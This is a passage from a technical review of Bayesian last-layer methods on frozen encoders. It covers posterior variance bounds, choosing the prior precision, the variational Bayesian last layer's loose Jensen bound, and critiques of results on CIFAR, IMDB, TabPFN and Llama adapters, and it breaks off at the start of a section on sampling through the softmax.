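If a two-class head on 1,024 features gives every training example a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, every curvature is 0.09 and the average logit variance is at most $1{,}024/(0.09\,N)$. With 100,000 examples this bound is about 0.11, which is a standard deviation of 0.34 on a logit of size 2.2. At that variance, a single draw of the weights typically moves a probability of 0.9 to between 0.87 and 0.93, and averaging over draws lowers it by less than half a percentage point. With 1,000 examples the bound is about 11, a standard deviation of 3.4, and plausible heads could give different classes the higher probability.

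These limits apply to the training inputs, each of which helped to narrow the posterior in its own direction. Leaving out example $n$ while keeping the other curvatures fixed raises its variance from $v$ to $v/(1 - c_n v)$. With 100,000 examples, $c_n v$ averages at most 0.01, so new inputs from the same source have almost the same variance as the training inputs. With 1,000 examples and a weak prior, $c_n v$ can be close to 1, and the variance for a new input can be many times larger. With so few examples, at least 24 of the 1,024 directions have no training data, and only the prior limits the variance in those directions.

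The limit depends on the curvature as well as the number of examples. If the head had fitted its 100,000 examples with probabilities of 0.999, the curvature would be about 0.001 and the limit would be 10 instead of 0.11. When a head fits its training set this confidently, the prior precision mostly determines the width of the posterior.

At a fixed curvature, though, more data always reduces the variance. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* treats this as a defect, because precision accumulates without bound, the covariance shrinks to zero, and the head's predictions become those of a single set of weights. To prevent this, it models the weights as drifting slightly between batches, which adds variance $q$ at each step. If each batch contributes precision $\lambda$ along some direction, the variance there settles near $\sqrt{q/\lambda}$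 instead of zero.

With a frozen encoder, however, there is no drift for $q$ to describe. If the linear head is the right model, the posterior should narrow with more data, and $q$ in effect discounts old examples. The stronger argument for a variance floor is that the model is never quite right, and a narrow posterior over the wrong family of heads is overconfident. Bayes' rule does not supply a value for the floor, so it has to be tuned like any other hyperparameter.

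### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision $\alpha$ sets the cap on the variance and determines how much of the posterior's width comes from directions that the data don't constrain. Training a head with weight decay already implies a value of $\alpha$. Training code usually applies weight decay to the average loss, as in $L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, so $\alpha = N\lambda$ for $N$ training examples. A decay of $10^{-4}$ therefore means $\alpha = 10$ with 100,000 examples but $\alpha = 0.1$ with 1,000.

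*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) notes that people often keep the trained weights and choose a new $\alpha$ for the covariance. Kristiadi and colleagues find this useful when the trained network is available but its training settings are not. However, the Gaussian's centre then comes from one prior and its width from another, so the Gaussian no longer approximates the posterior under a single prior.

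The marginal likelihood provides a way to choose $\alpha$ without held-out data. It is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before seeing them, averaged over all weights drawn from the prior. The Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \alpha) \approx \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat{w}) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\Big(1 + \frac{g_i}{\alpha}\Big).$$

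A wide prior (small $\alpha$) shrinks the second term but increases the third, which grows with how much the data narrow the prior. With $\hat{w}$ fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = \gamma / \lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2$, so the best prior variance is the squared length of the weight vector divided by the effective number of parameters. Because $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha$, software has to solve for $\alpha$ iteratively. Daxberger and colleagues made this the default in their library, together with a Kronecker-factored covariance for the last layer.

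The alternative is to try a range of prior variances and keep the one with the lowest validation NLL. Kristiadi and colleagues prove for two-class problems that confidence falls steadily as the prior variance rises, so a large prior variance will correct overconfidence on unusual inputs but cause underconfidence on ordinary ones. They argue that validation NLL gives little information about how confident the head should be on inputs unlike the training data, because validation examples resemble that data. Their own criterion also rewards uncertain predictions on images of random noise, so the chosen variance depends on which unusual inputs the developer thought of.

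*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) compares ways of choosing the prior precision for a Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, which are small low-rank updates that adapt a pretrained language model to a task. These weights are not a last layer, but choosing the prior precision works the same way. The experiments used four text-classification tasks with 64 to 4,096 training examples and changed only the precision between methods. The paper's own estimate of the precision, computed before fine-tuning, gave lower test NLL than the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Searching on validation data lowered test NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09.

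Most of that last gap disappeared once they fitted a temperature to the predictions made with their estimate. From 256 examples upwards, the remaining difference was at most 0.01. Much of the search's gain therefore came from a better overall confidence level, which temperature scaling provides with little extra computation. With 64 examples, the validation set had only 13, and fitting a temperature made NLL worse for every method. Validation NLL was also a poor guide to recognising unfamiliar text. On the three sentiment tasks, the precision from the early estimate gave a higher AUROC than the one from validation search in 30 of 34 runs.

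The prior can be wider in some directions than in others. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that a Bayesian last layer understates uncertainty because it leaves out the earlier layers' weights. They use a linear map $A$ to predict, from the last layer's features, how the output responds to small changes in those weights. They then replace the prior covariance $I$ in the variance formula above with $I + A^\top A$, so the earlier layers enter only as a wider prior on the head. They prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than the standard one. Both variances still shrink to zero as data accumulate.

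In tests by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, this lowered CIFAR-10 NLL from 0.58 to 0.56 and ECE from 0.046 to 0.029, and it improved NLL on all five regression datasets. These results are limited evidence for frozen encoders because they trained their networks on the task itself and their formulas set $\alpha = 1$ for the standard head. Tuning $\alpha$ might have given that head part of the same gain.

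### A covariance that does not depend on the residuals

The labels enter the covariance formula only through $\hat{w}$. Two examples with the same features and predicted probability therefore contribute equally to the covariance, even if the head got one right and the other badly wrong. Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, explains why this happens and what its drawbacks are.

The argument starts from the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the training objective for variational heads. Its negative is the average loss over weight draws plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Procházka splits the average loss on each example into two parts:

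$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y_n \mid z_n)\big] = -\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[p(y_n \mid z_n)\big] + \text{gap}_n$$

Here $q$ is the distribution over the weights. The first term on the right is the NLL of the averaged prediction, which is the prediction the head makes. The gap is the gain from averaging, as in an ensemble, so it is never negative and grows with disagreement between weight draws.

Suppose that the logit variance of one example rises slightly from zero, and let $e = y - p$ be its residual. The NLL of the averaged prediction changes by $\frac{1}{2}(c - e^2)$ per unit of variance, so more variance helps where the squared residual exceeds the curvature $c$. The gap changes by $\frac{1}{2}e^2$, so the two changes add up to $\frac{1}{2}c$ and the residual cancels. Maximizing the ELBO therefore sets the covariance from curvature alone, as the Laplace approximation does, and the optimal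 Gaussian satisfies the same formula with each $c_n$ averaged over the weight draws. Procházka proves this for Gaussian regression, Poisson counts and two-class classification.

To measure the drawback, Procházka froze a model's features and average predictions and refitted only the covariance, in two ways. One refit minimised the NLL of the averaged prediction, and the covariance could take any value. In the other, the covariance had to follow the posterior formula.

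| Data | Assumed noise | Extra test NLL with the posterior covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small regression sets | Gaussian, fitted variance | 0.23 (median) |
| Five other regression sets, mostly larger | Gaussian, fitted variance | 0.16 (median) |
| Bike rentals | Poisson | 2.4 |
| Weekly influenza counts | Poisson | 9.8 |
| Shares of news articles | Poisson | 48.2 |
| Counts without excess spread | Poisson | 0.00 to 0.01 |

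The degradation is small for regression because the fitted noise variance absorbs the average size of the residuals, so only their variation from input to input is lost. When Procházka fixed the noise at the value from the unrestricted refit, the degradation rose on every dataset, and on one synthetic set it went from 0.21 to 8.5. A Poisson distribution has no separate noise parameter, since its variance always equals its mean, so it can't absorb extra variation in the counts. Switching to a negative binomial, which has a parameter for the extra spread, cut the degradation to between 0.01 and 0.05 on three sets where it had been 2 to 9. The remedy for overdispersed counts is therefore a better noise model, and the shape of the covariance matters much less.

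Heads actually trained on the ELBO had smaller penalties than estimated from the refit, at most 2.1 on random splits of the count data, because early stopping ended training for many of them before they reached the posterior. The two regression sets that used features from a frozen encoder had some of the smallest penalties, with medians of 0.005 on text and 0.056 on photographs of faces.

Procházka did not measure the harm from ignoring residuals in classification, but it is probably different there because a yes-or-no label has no spread beyond what its probability implies. If the true probability of class 1 is $\pi$ and the head predicts $p$, the expected value of $e^2 - c$ is $(\pi - p)(1 - 2p)$. For $p$ above one half, this is positive only when $\pi < p$, meaning the head is overconfident. A classifier's unused residuals are therefore a sign of miscalibration, and temperature scaling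 can already correct the average miscalibration. Ignoring them seems unlikely to do as much harm as it does for counts.

### What a freed covariance loses

A covariance that follows the residuals predicts better on familiar data, but its variance no longer identifies unfamiliar inputs. Procházka tested this on three regression tasks by checking whether the variance due to the weights was higher on data from another source, scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The tests compared sentence pairs with news articles, faces with CIFAR pictures, and red wines with white.

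| Source of the variance | Text | Images | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance trained for predictive NLL | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Posterior covariance | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Posterior covariance, diagonal | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The covariance trained for predictive NLL was better on ordinary test data by 0.06 to 1.28, but worse at detecting the shift on every task. The posterior covariance is large wherever the training features were sparse, which helps detect shift. Training for predictive NLL makes the variance large where the residuals were large, which can be in the middle of the training data. The diagonal version lost much of the detection ability on text and images, as the two-feature example suggests.

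The models in the table had different features because Procházka trained a separate small network on top of the frozen encoder for each. A further experiment removed this difference by refitting the posterior covariance on the features of the model trained for predictive NLL. This gave AUROCs of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.94, so those features still contained most of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Procházka concludes that a head can use a covariance trained for predictive NLL to make its predictions and a separate posterior covariance, computed in closed form from the same features, to flag inputs unlike the training data.

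## Training a variational last layer

Last-layer Laplace computes a covariance in one step after training has finished. Variational inference learns the means and covariances of the weights together by gradient descent on minibatches. This avoids inverting a large matrix, and training can resume when new labels arrive. However, the objective averages the log-likelihood over the weights, and this average has no closed form under a softmax. Practitioners either estimate it by sampling or replace it with a bound, and the bound changes how wide the fitted posterior becomes.

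### The shape of the Gaussian

The usual variational posterior gives each class's weight vector its own Gaussian:

$$q(W) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(w_k \mid \bar{w}_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Giving each class its own covariance $\Sigma_k$ ignores correlations between the weights of different classes. A diagonal $\Sigma_k$ has one variance per weight. A low-rank covariance, $D_k + U_k U_k^\top$, adds a $d \times r$ matrix $U_k$ to the diagonal matrix $D_k$. To keep a dense covariance positive definite during gradient training, Harrison and colleagues write it as $P_k P_k^\top$, where $P_k$ is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal.

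| Shape | Numbers per class | Total for 100 classes and 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | $d$ | 0.1 million |
| Low-rank, $r = 10$ | $(r+1)d$ | 1.1 million |
| Dense | $d(d+1)/2$ | 52 million |

The means add another 0.1 million in each case. Computing the logit variances of one input takes about as many multiplications as there are numbers in the last column.

A diagonal covariance loses the correlations between weights and also makes the approximate posterior too narrow. In the two-feature head whose 100 examples all had features $(1,1)$, each weight has a posterior variance of $10/19 \approx 0.53$, but the best diagonal Gaussian gives it 0.1. Variational fitting heavily penalises a distribution for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so a Gaussian that cannot represent the correlation shrinks to reduce its spread beyond the posterior in the posterior's narrowest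 direction.

Low-rank covariances fit the posterior poorly when labels are scarce. Each column of $U_k$ widens the Gaussian along one direction, but ten examples narrow the posterior along at most ten directions and leave the other 1,014 as wide as the prior. Putting the low-rank part into the precision instead, as $\Sigma_k^{-1} = \alpha I + V_k V_k^\top$, represents that posterior with ten columns of $V_k$.

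### The ELBO and the weight of its KL term

The marginal likelihood has no closed form for a softmax head, so variational fitting maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, the ELBO:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \ge \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, W)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The difference between the two sides is the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so maximising the right-hand side over $q$ finds the closest Gaussian of the chosen shape. With the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1}I)$, the KL term is, up to a constant,

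$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\alpha \lVert \bar{w}_k \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_k - \log\det \Sigma_k\Big].$$

The first part is ordinary weight decay on the means. The trace pushes the variances down and the log-determinant pushes them up, and without data the two balance at the prior variance $1/\alpha$. Harrison and colleagues fix $\alpha$ at 1 by default. Another option is to maximize the ELBO over $\alpha$, which for a given $q$ gives $\alpha = Kd / \sum_k (\lVert \bar{w}_k \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_k)$.

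Training code normally averages the loss over examples, so the KL term needs a weight of $1/N$. Omitting this weight with 50,000 examples makes the term 50,000 times too strong, and the head barely moves away from its prior. If the stored features include several augmented copies of each image, counting every copy as a new example narrows the posterior, although the copies add little information.

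Many Bayesian deep-learning papers multiply the term by a further factor $\lambda < 1$ because the predictions often improve. For a linear head, the effect on the covariance follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \alpha I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{n} c_n\, \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, every example counts ten times. This reduces the posterior variance by nearly a factor of ten along directions that the data cover well, but doesn't change it along directions they don't cover. With few labels, the prior precision $\alpha$ therefore affects the width of the posterior more than $\lambda$ does.

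Harrison and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.001 by factors of ten while training a network and its variational head together on CIFAR-10. The test NLL was 0.160, 0.162, 0.168 and 0.160, respectively. The formula predicts this insensitivity for 50,000 images in ten classes, where the variance on familiar inputs is already small, so the sweep is weak evidence about heads trained on a few hundred examples.

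### The noise that sampling adds

The standard way to estimate the expected log-likelihood is the reparameterisation trick, which draws weights as $w_k = \bar{w}_k + P_k \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ standard normal, computes the cross-entropy and differentiates through the draw. The resulting gradient is correct on average but noisy. If a whole batch shares one draw of the weights, all its examples share the noise from that draw, and a larger batch does not average it away.

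A last layer allows a better estimate because its logits are themselves Gaussian. Instead of $Kd$ weights, the program can draw $K$ logits separately for each example:

$$z_k = \bar{w}_k^\top \phi(x) + \sqrt{v_k(x)}\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$$

The errors of different examples are then independent and shrink as the batch grows.

The remaining noise depends on the width of the posterior. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the loss on a class 1 example with respect to its logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Suppose the mean logit is 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.34, the limit worked out earlier for 100,000 examples and 1,024 features, logits sampled within one standard deviation of the mean give gradients between $-0.13$ and $-0.07$. With a standard deviation of 3.4, the limit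 for 1,000 examples, the gradients range from $-0.77$ to $-0.004$. Sampling is therefore noisiest when labels are scarce, which is also when a Bayesian head can help most.

### VBLL's objective

The variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) of Harrison and colleagues removes the draws from training by using Jensen's inequality twice. By this inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

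Its first use produces the ELBO itself. The marginal likelihood is an average over $q$, and moving the logarithm inside gives the bound:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\,p(W)}{q(W)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid W)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

With the mean logits $m_k(x) = \bar{w}_k^\top \phi(x)$, the expected log-probability of one example's label is

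$$m_{y}(x) - \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}\Big].$$

The second part has no closed form. Jensen's inequality now moves the logarithm outside the expectation, which can only increase the amount subtracted. The expectation of $e^{z_k}$ for a Gaussian logit is $e^{m_k + v_k/2}$, so the training objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[m_{y_n}(x_n) - \log\sum_{k} \exp\big(m_k(x_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}v_k(x_n)\big)\Big] - \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

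This is ordinary cross-entropy with half of each logit's variance added inside the sum over classes. With zero variance, it reduces to the deterministic head's loss. Harrison and colleagues also allow a separate noise variance for each logit, which they add to $v_k$. For regression, the ELBO has a closed form after the first step, and the bound is exact when $q$ equals the true posterior.

### Why the bound is not tight

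In classification, the second use of Jensen's inequality leaves a gap even if $q$ is the exact posterior. For example, if two classes both have logits with mean 0 and no variance, the loss is 0.69. If each logit has a variance of 1, the expected loss rises to 0.90, but VBLL's objective uses 1.19 instead. Uncertainty in the weights therefore increases the loss by 0.21 under the ELBO and by 0.50 under the bound.

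For small variances, the ELBO charges $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)v_k$ per example and VBLL charges $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k v_k$. The covariance that maximises VBLL's objective satisfies

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = \alpha I + \sum_{n} \tilde{p}_{nk}\, \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top,$$

where $\tilde{p}_{nk}$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ with the half-variances included. This has the same form as the Laplace covariance, but the curvature $p(1-p)$ has become $p$. For an example that the head assigns to its class with probability 0.99, the weight rises from about 0.01 to 0.99. Confidently classified examples constrain the weights least in the true posterior and most in VBLL's.

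This makes the posterior narrower. In the earlier case of 100,000 examples at a probability of 0.9, the average logit variance was at most 0.11. With two balanced classes, VBLL's weights limit it to about 0.023 for a class's own examples. The means change much less. If an input's logits all have the same variance, the half-variances cancel in $\tilde{p}$, and the input contributes the same gradient to the means as it would in a deterministic head. Harrison and colleagues note that tighter closed-form bounds exist and say they chose this one for simplicity.

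Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, measured the gap between the bound and a 50-draw estimate of the ELBO while training a VBLL on a language model. The gap was 8.27 at the start, fell below 0.35 after 50 steps and stayed there up to step 400, and they conclude that the bound is tight enough. But for small variances the gap is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2 v_k$, so it closes whenever the variances shrink, and training on the bound shrinks them. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the posterior has the right width.

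### What it costs

A dense VBLL needs on the order of $Kd^2$ operations per example, and a diagonal one needs $Kd$, like an ordinary linear head. Harrison and colleagues say the method adds almost no computation. On CIFAR-10, a training step took about 5% longer with a VBLL than without (0.338 seconds versus 0.321).

Most of that time went into the encoder, which ran on every batch. With stored features, only the head has to run, and for 1,024 features a dense VBLL needs about 500 times as many multiplications as a linear probe. This is still manageable for moderate problems. One pass over 100,000 stored examples in 100 classes takes about 5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the covariances alone would take up 8 gigabytes, so diagonal or low-rank covariances are more practical.

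Only the training is "sampling-free". To predict, the head still has to average the softmax over draws of the logits or approximate that average. The draws take little compute because the encoder runs only once.

### The generative variant

Harrison and colleagues also propose a head that models the features instead of the labels. It assumes that the feature vectors of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and a noise covariance $R$ that all classes share. The uncertain quantities are now the class means, each with a variational posterior $\mathcal{N}(\bar{\mu}_k, \Sigma_k)$. Averaging over that posterior only widens the Gaussian:

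$$p(\phi \mid y = k) = \mathcal{N}(\phi \mid \bar{\mu}_k,\, R + \Sigma_k)$$

Bayes' rule combines these densities with the class frequencies to give class probabilities, so prediction needs no sampling. The boundaries between classes are quadratic instead of linear. Training still maximises the probability of the labels and needs the second use of Jensen's inequality, so this bound is loose too. There is no computationally efficient way to handle a dense $R + \Sigma_k$ in training, so $R$ and $\Sigma_k$ both have to be diagonal.

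### First results on frozen features

VBLL can train together with the encoder or afterwards, which the paper calls post-training. In post-training, the objective is the same but the encoder's weights stay fixed, and the means can start from the trained deterministic head. A good starting point shortens training. *BMDS-Net* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a brain-tumour segmentation network for 150 epochs, then needed 30 more to fine-tune a sampled Bayesian version of its final layer. The Bayesian version's ECE was 0.0037, close to the 0.0035 of a three-network ensemble that took about two and a half times as much training.

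Harrison and colleagues provided the first evidence for VBLL on image classification, using Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. The table shows the plain network and three heads they fitted to it afterwards. The last column is the AUROC for distinguishing test images from images in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

| Data | Head | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
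| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.8% | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | VBLL | 96.4% | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer Laplace | 96.3% | 0.133 | 0.010 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative VBLL | 96.4% | 0.533 | 0.035 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 80.4% | 0.941 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 | VBLL | 80.7% | 0.831 | 0.063 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer Laplace | 80.4% | 1.048 | 0.210 | 0.834 |
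| CIFAR-100 | Generative VBLL | 80.6% | 3.026 | 0.186 | 0.638 |

VBLL clearly improved NLL and ECE on CIFAR-100 and barely changed them on CIFAR-10. Last-layer Laplace changed ECE much more than VBLL on both datasets, lowering it on CIFAR-10 and raising it on CIFAR-100. This fits a VBLL posterior that is narrower than the curvature implies. Laplace's posterior was probably too wide on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was 0.210, and a different prior precision might have corrected this. Training VBLL and the encoder together gave an NLL of 0.160 on CIFAR-10 and 0.913 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, fitting the head after training the encoder gave a better NLL.

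The generative head's NLL of 3.026 is extreme for a classifier with 80.6% accuracy. Even if its correct predictions had zero loss, its mistakes would have an average loss of 15.6, which corresponds to a probability of about two in ten million for the true class. A likely cause is the diagonal noise covariance, which treats features as independent within a class. When several features carry the same information, the head counts that evidence several times and becomes far too confident. A frozen encoder cannot adapt its features to the independence assumption, but an encoder trained with this head can. With such training, the NLL was 0.174 on CIFAR-10 and 0.945 on CIFAR-100, close to the plain network's.

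These rows are limited evidence about pretrained encoders because the encoder was trained on the same CIFAR images as the heads, so its features separated those images better than new ones. The heads and the plain network may also not have used identical features. Laplace doesn't change the mean weights, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is half a point higher than the plain network's. VBLL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied by 0.02 points between seeds, against 0.29 for the plain network. Some of the later heads seem to have started from a different set of trained networks, perhaps a single one. The 0.11 gain in NLL on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the plain network's variation of 0.016 between seeds, so the choice of network probably doesn't explain it.

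More seriously, the table omits a temperature-scaled plain network. An ECE of 0.107 usually means general overconfidence, and dividing the logits by a single constant can reduce that overconfidence. The table also has no deterministic head refitted for the same number of steps, so VBLL's gain on CIFAR-100 could come from the extra training or from a better overall confidence level.

### Sentiment with few labels

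Harrison and colleagues used OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as the encoder for film reviews from the IMDB dataset. Each review's features were the 12,288 last-layer outputs for its final token. They trained the heads to tell positive reviews from negative ones on 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 examples, with three seeds per size, and evaluated them on all 25,000 test reviews.

Both VBLL variants had significantly lower NLL and ECE than the deterministic network at the smaller training sizes. The covariance formula predicts the largest effect at these sizes, because with ten examples the posterior stays close to the prior in almost every direction of feature space.

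Every model used the same stored vectors from the frozen language model, but each also trained two linear layers between those vectors and the head, so the VBLL and the deterministic head received different features. With ten examples, a deterministic network of this size can fit every label and keep raising its confidence. Stronger weight decay or early stopping might have reduced the difference between the heads, so the test doesn't show how much of it came from averaging over weights. Temperature scaling would have been hard to apply with only ten labelled reviews.

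### A variational head on TabPFN

*Uncertainty-Aware Tabular Prediction* (Ramalingam, 2025) trained a variational head on the output of TabPFN's final encoder layer for three medical datasets. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It classifies a new row by reading the labelled rows along with it, without gradient training on the new table.

The head that this paper calls a VBLL has an independent Gaussian for each weight and is trained by sampling weights, unlike the sampling-free method of the same name. The weight on the KL term changes on a schedule over 50 epochs. The ranges below cover five settings of this schedule and the initial weights and variances.

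| Data | TabPFN's NLL | Variational head's NLL | TabPFN's AUROC | Variational head's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.054 | 0.356–0.395 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Diabetes | 0.516 | 0.710–0.750 | 0.808 | 0.802–0.804 |
| Heart disease | 0.390 | 0.534–0.552 | 0.909 | 0.912–0.915 |

AUROC measures how well the probabilities rank patients with the condition above those without it. The rankings were as good as TabPFN's, but the probabilities were much worse. On the diabetes data, predicting 0.5 for every patient would give an NLL of 0.69, which is better than all five heads. Because the rankings were still good, refitting the scale and offset of the logits could probably have corrected most of the error in the probabilities.

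On the breast-cancer data, the variational head's poor calibration seems to come from underconfidence, not the overconfidence to which Ramalingam attributes it. The head misclassified about 2.3% of cases, which can add at most 0.023 to its Brier score, but the score was at least 0.094. The rest must come from correct predictions made with low confidence, around 0.7 on average. The paper also reports a higher ECE for the variational head on all three datasets, but those values are not comparable with ordinary ECE, which weights bins by size. In a two-class problem, ordinary ECE cannot exceed the NLL, yet TabPFN's reported ECE on the breast-cancer data is 0.189 and its NLL is 0.054. The calculation probably averaged the 40 bins without weighting them.

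This study froze the encoder but used TabPFN's own output as the reference, which comes from a head pretrained on a vast number of synthetic tables. It did not include a deterministic head trained on the extracted features. The result therefore shows that replacing TabPFN's head with one trained from scratch on a small table made its probabilities worse, but not whether the Bayesian part helped or hurt.

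### The probly benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 uncertainty methods on images in *probly*, a paper on the Python library of the same name. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and the ImageNet networks for 20 epochs from pretrained weights. The encoders were therefore not frozen, and the VBLL and plain networks each had their own features. VBLL used dense covariances on CIFAR-10 and diagonal ones on ImageNet.

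In selective prediction, the classifier declines its most uncertain cases. The score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over increasing shares of declined cases. The other columns are AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images that are either similar to the training classes (near) or very different from them (far).

| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
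|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| VBLL | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.812 | 0.861 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ten linear heads, one encoder | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Ten separate networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

VBLL was worse than the plain network at recognising unfamiliar images in all four comparisons, by 5 to 9 points. In the 2024 results, VBLL had matched or beaten the plain network on the same kind of test. One difference is that Harrison and colleagues scored images by the highest softmax probability after averaging over draws, while Hofman and colleagues used the mutual information, which depends only on how much the draws disagree. If VBLL's posterior is too narrow in the wrong places, this will degrade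 its mutual information more than its averaged probabilities. The diagonal covariance on ImageNet may also have contributed.

The ten linear heads on one CIFAR-10 encoder did no better than chance, as expected of heads that converge to nearly the same weights.

VBLL did better at choosing which images to label next. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds was 0.824, compared with 0.815 for the plain network with its best selection rule and 0.843 for the ten separate networks. On one of two tabular datasets, it scored 0.78 to 0.82, below the 0.875 of a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. The benchmark evaluates VBLL by such rankings and accuracies and does not report its NLL or ECE, so it does not test the improvement in predicted probabilities seen on CIFAR-100.

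### Language models with trained adapters

Xiang and colleagues applied VBLL to the language model Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice and yes-or-no reasoning questions. They trained the VBLL together with adapters, which are small low-rank updates to the encoder's weights, so the encoder was not completely frozen. The deterministic reference used the same type of adapter but trained it separately, so its features differed from the VBLL's. The Laplace head used the same features as the deterministic one, so those two rows differ only in the head. The final version of their method kept VBLL's means and replaced its covariance with the Laplace approximation's covariance at those means.

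The table shows NLL, then ECE in percent, for five of the six tasks.

| Head | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1.02 / 17.0 | 0.79 / 9.0 | 0.90 / 18.6 | 0.48 / 8.6 | 0.27 / 2.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.61 / 8.4 | 0.36 / 5.4 | 0.55 / 8.3 | 0.39 / 6.2 | 0.27 / 2.0 |
| VBLL | 0.64 / 5.9 | 0.36 / 4.9 | 0.55 / 8.8 | 0.41 / 3.0 | 0.32 / 2.1 |
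| VBLL with Laplace covariance | 0.58 / 4.9 | 0.33 / 3.7 | 0.53 / 3.8 | 0.35 / 2.3 | 0.26 / 1.8 |

Both Bayesian heads had a much lower NLL than the deterministic head on four tasks. On BoolQ, where the deterministic head was already well calibrated, Laplace matched it and VBLL was worse. The deterministic head's ECEs of 9 to 19% suggest that temperature scaling, which was not among the baselines, would have removed part of the gap. The head was overconfident because the adapters had trained on the same questions as the head.

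In Xiang and colleagues' results, VBLL had lower ECE than last-layer Laplace on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA but slightly higher ECE on Winogrande and BoolQ, although they describe it as better calibrated on every dataset. On NLL, the stricter score, Laplace did at least as well on all five tasks, without changing how the model is trained.

Replacing VBLL's covariance improved both NLL and ECE on all five tasks, as expected if VBLL finds good means but its bound gives the posterior the wrong width. With the new covariance, VBLL also had a lower NLL than last-layer Laplace on each task, by 0.01 to 0.04. This advantage may come from better features, because VBLL trained its own adapters. If so, a head on a fully frozen encoder would not get it.

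## From uncertain logits to class probabilities

A Bayesian head with Gaussian weights gives every input a Gaussian over its logits, but users need class probabilities. The probability of a class is its softmax probability averaged over that Gaussian. Logit variance lowers confidence through this average, and in some heads it can also change the predicted class.

This Gaussian is exact for a linear head but not for hidden Bayesian layers. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bayesian layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) has skewed outputs. Approximating those outputs by a Gaussian understates the tails, mostly where training data are scarce. A linear head avoids this error, although a Gaussian may still be a poor fit to the true posterior over its weights.

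### Sampling through the softmax

In a two-class problem with one logit of mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is

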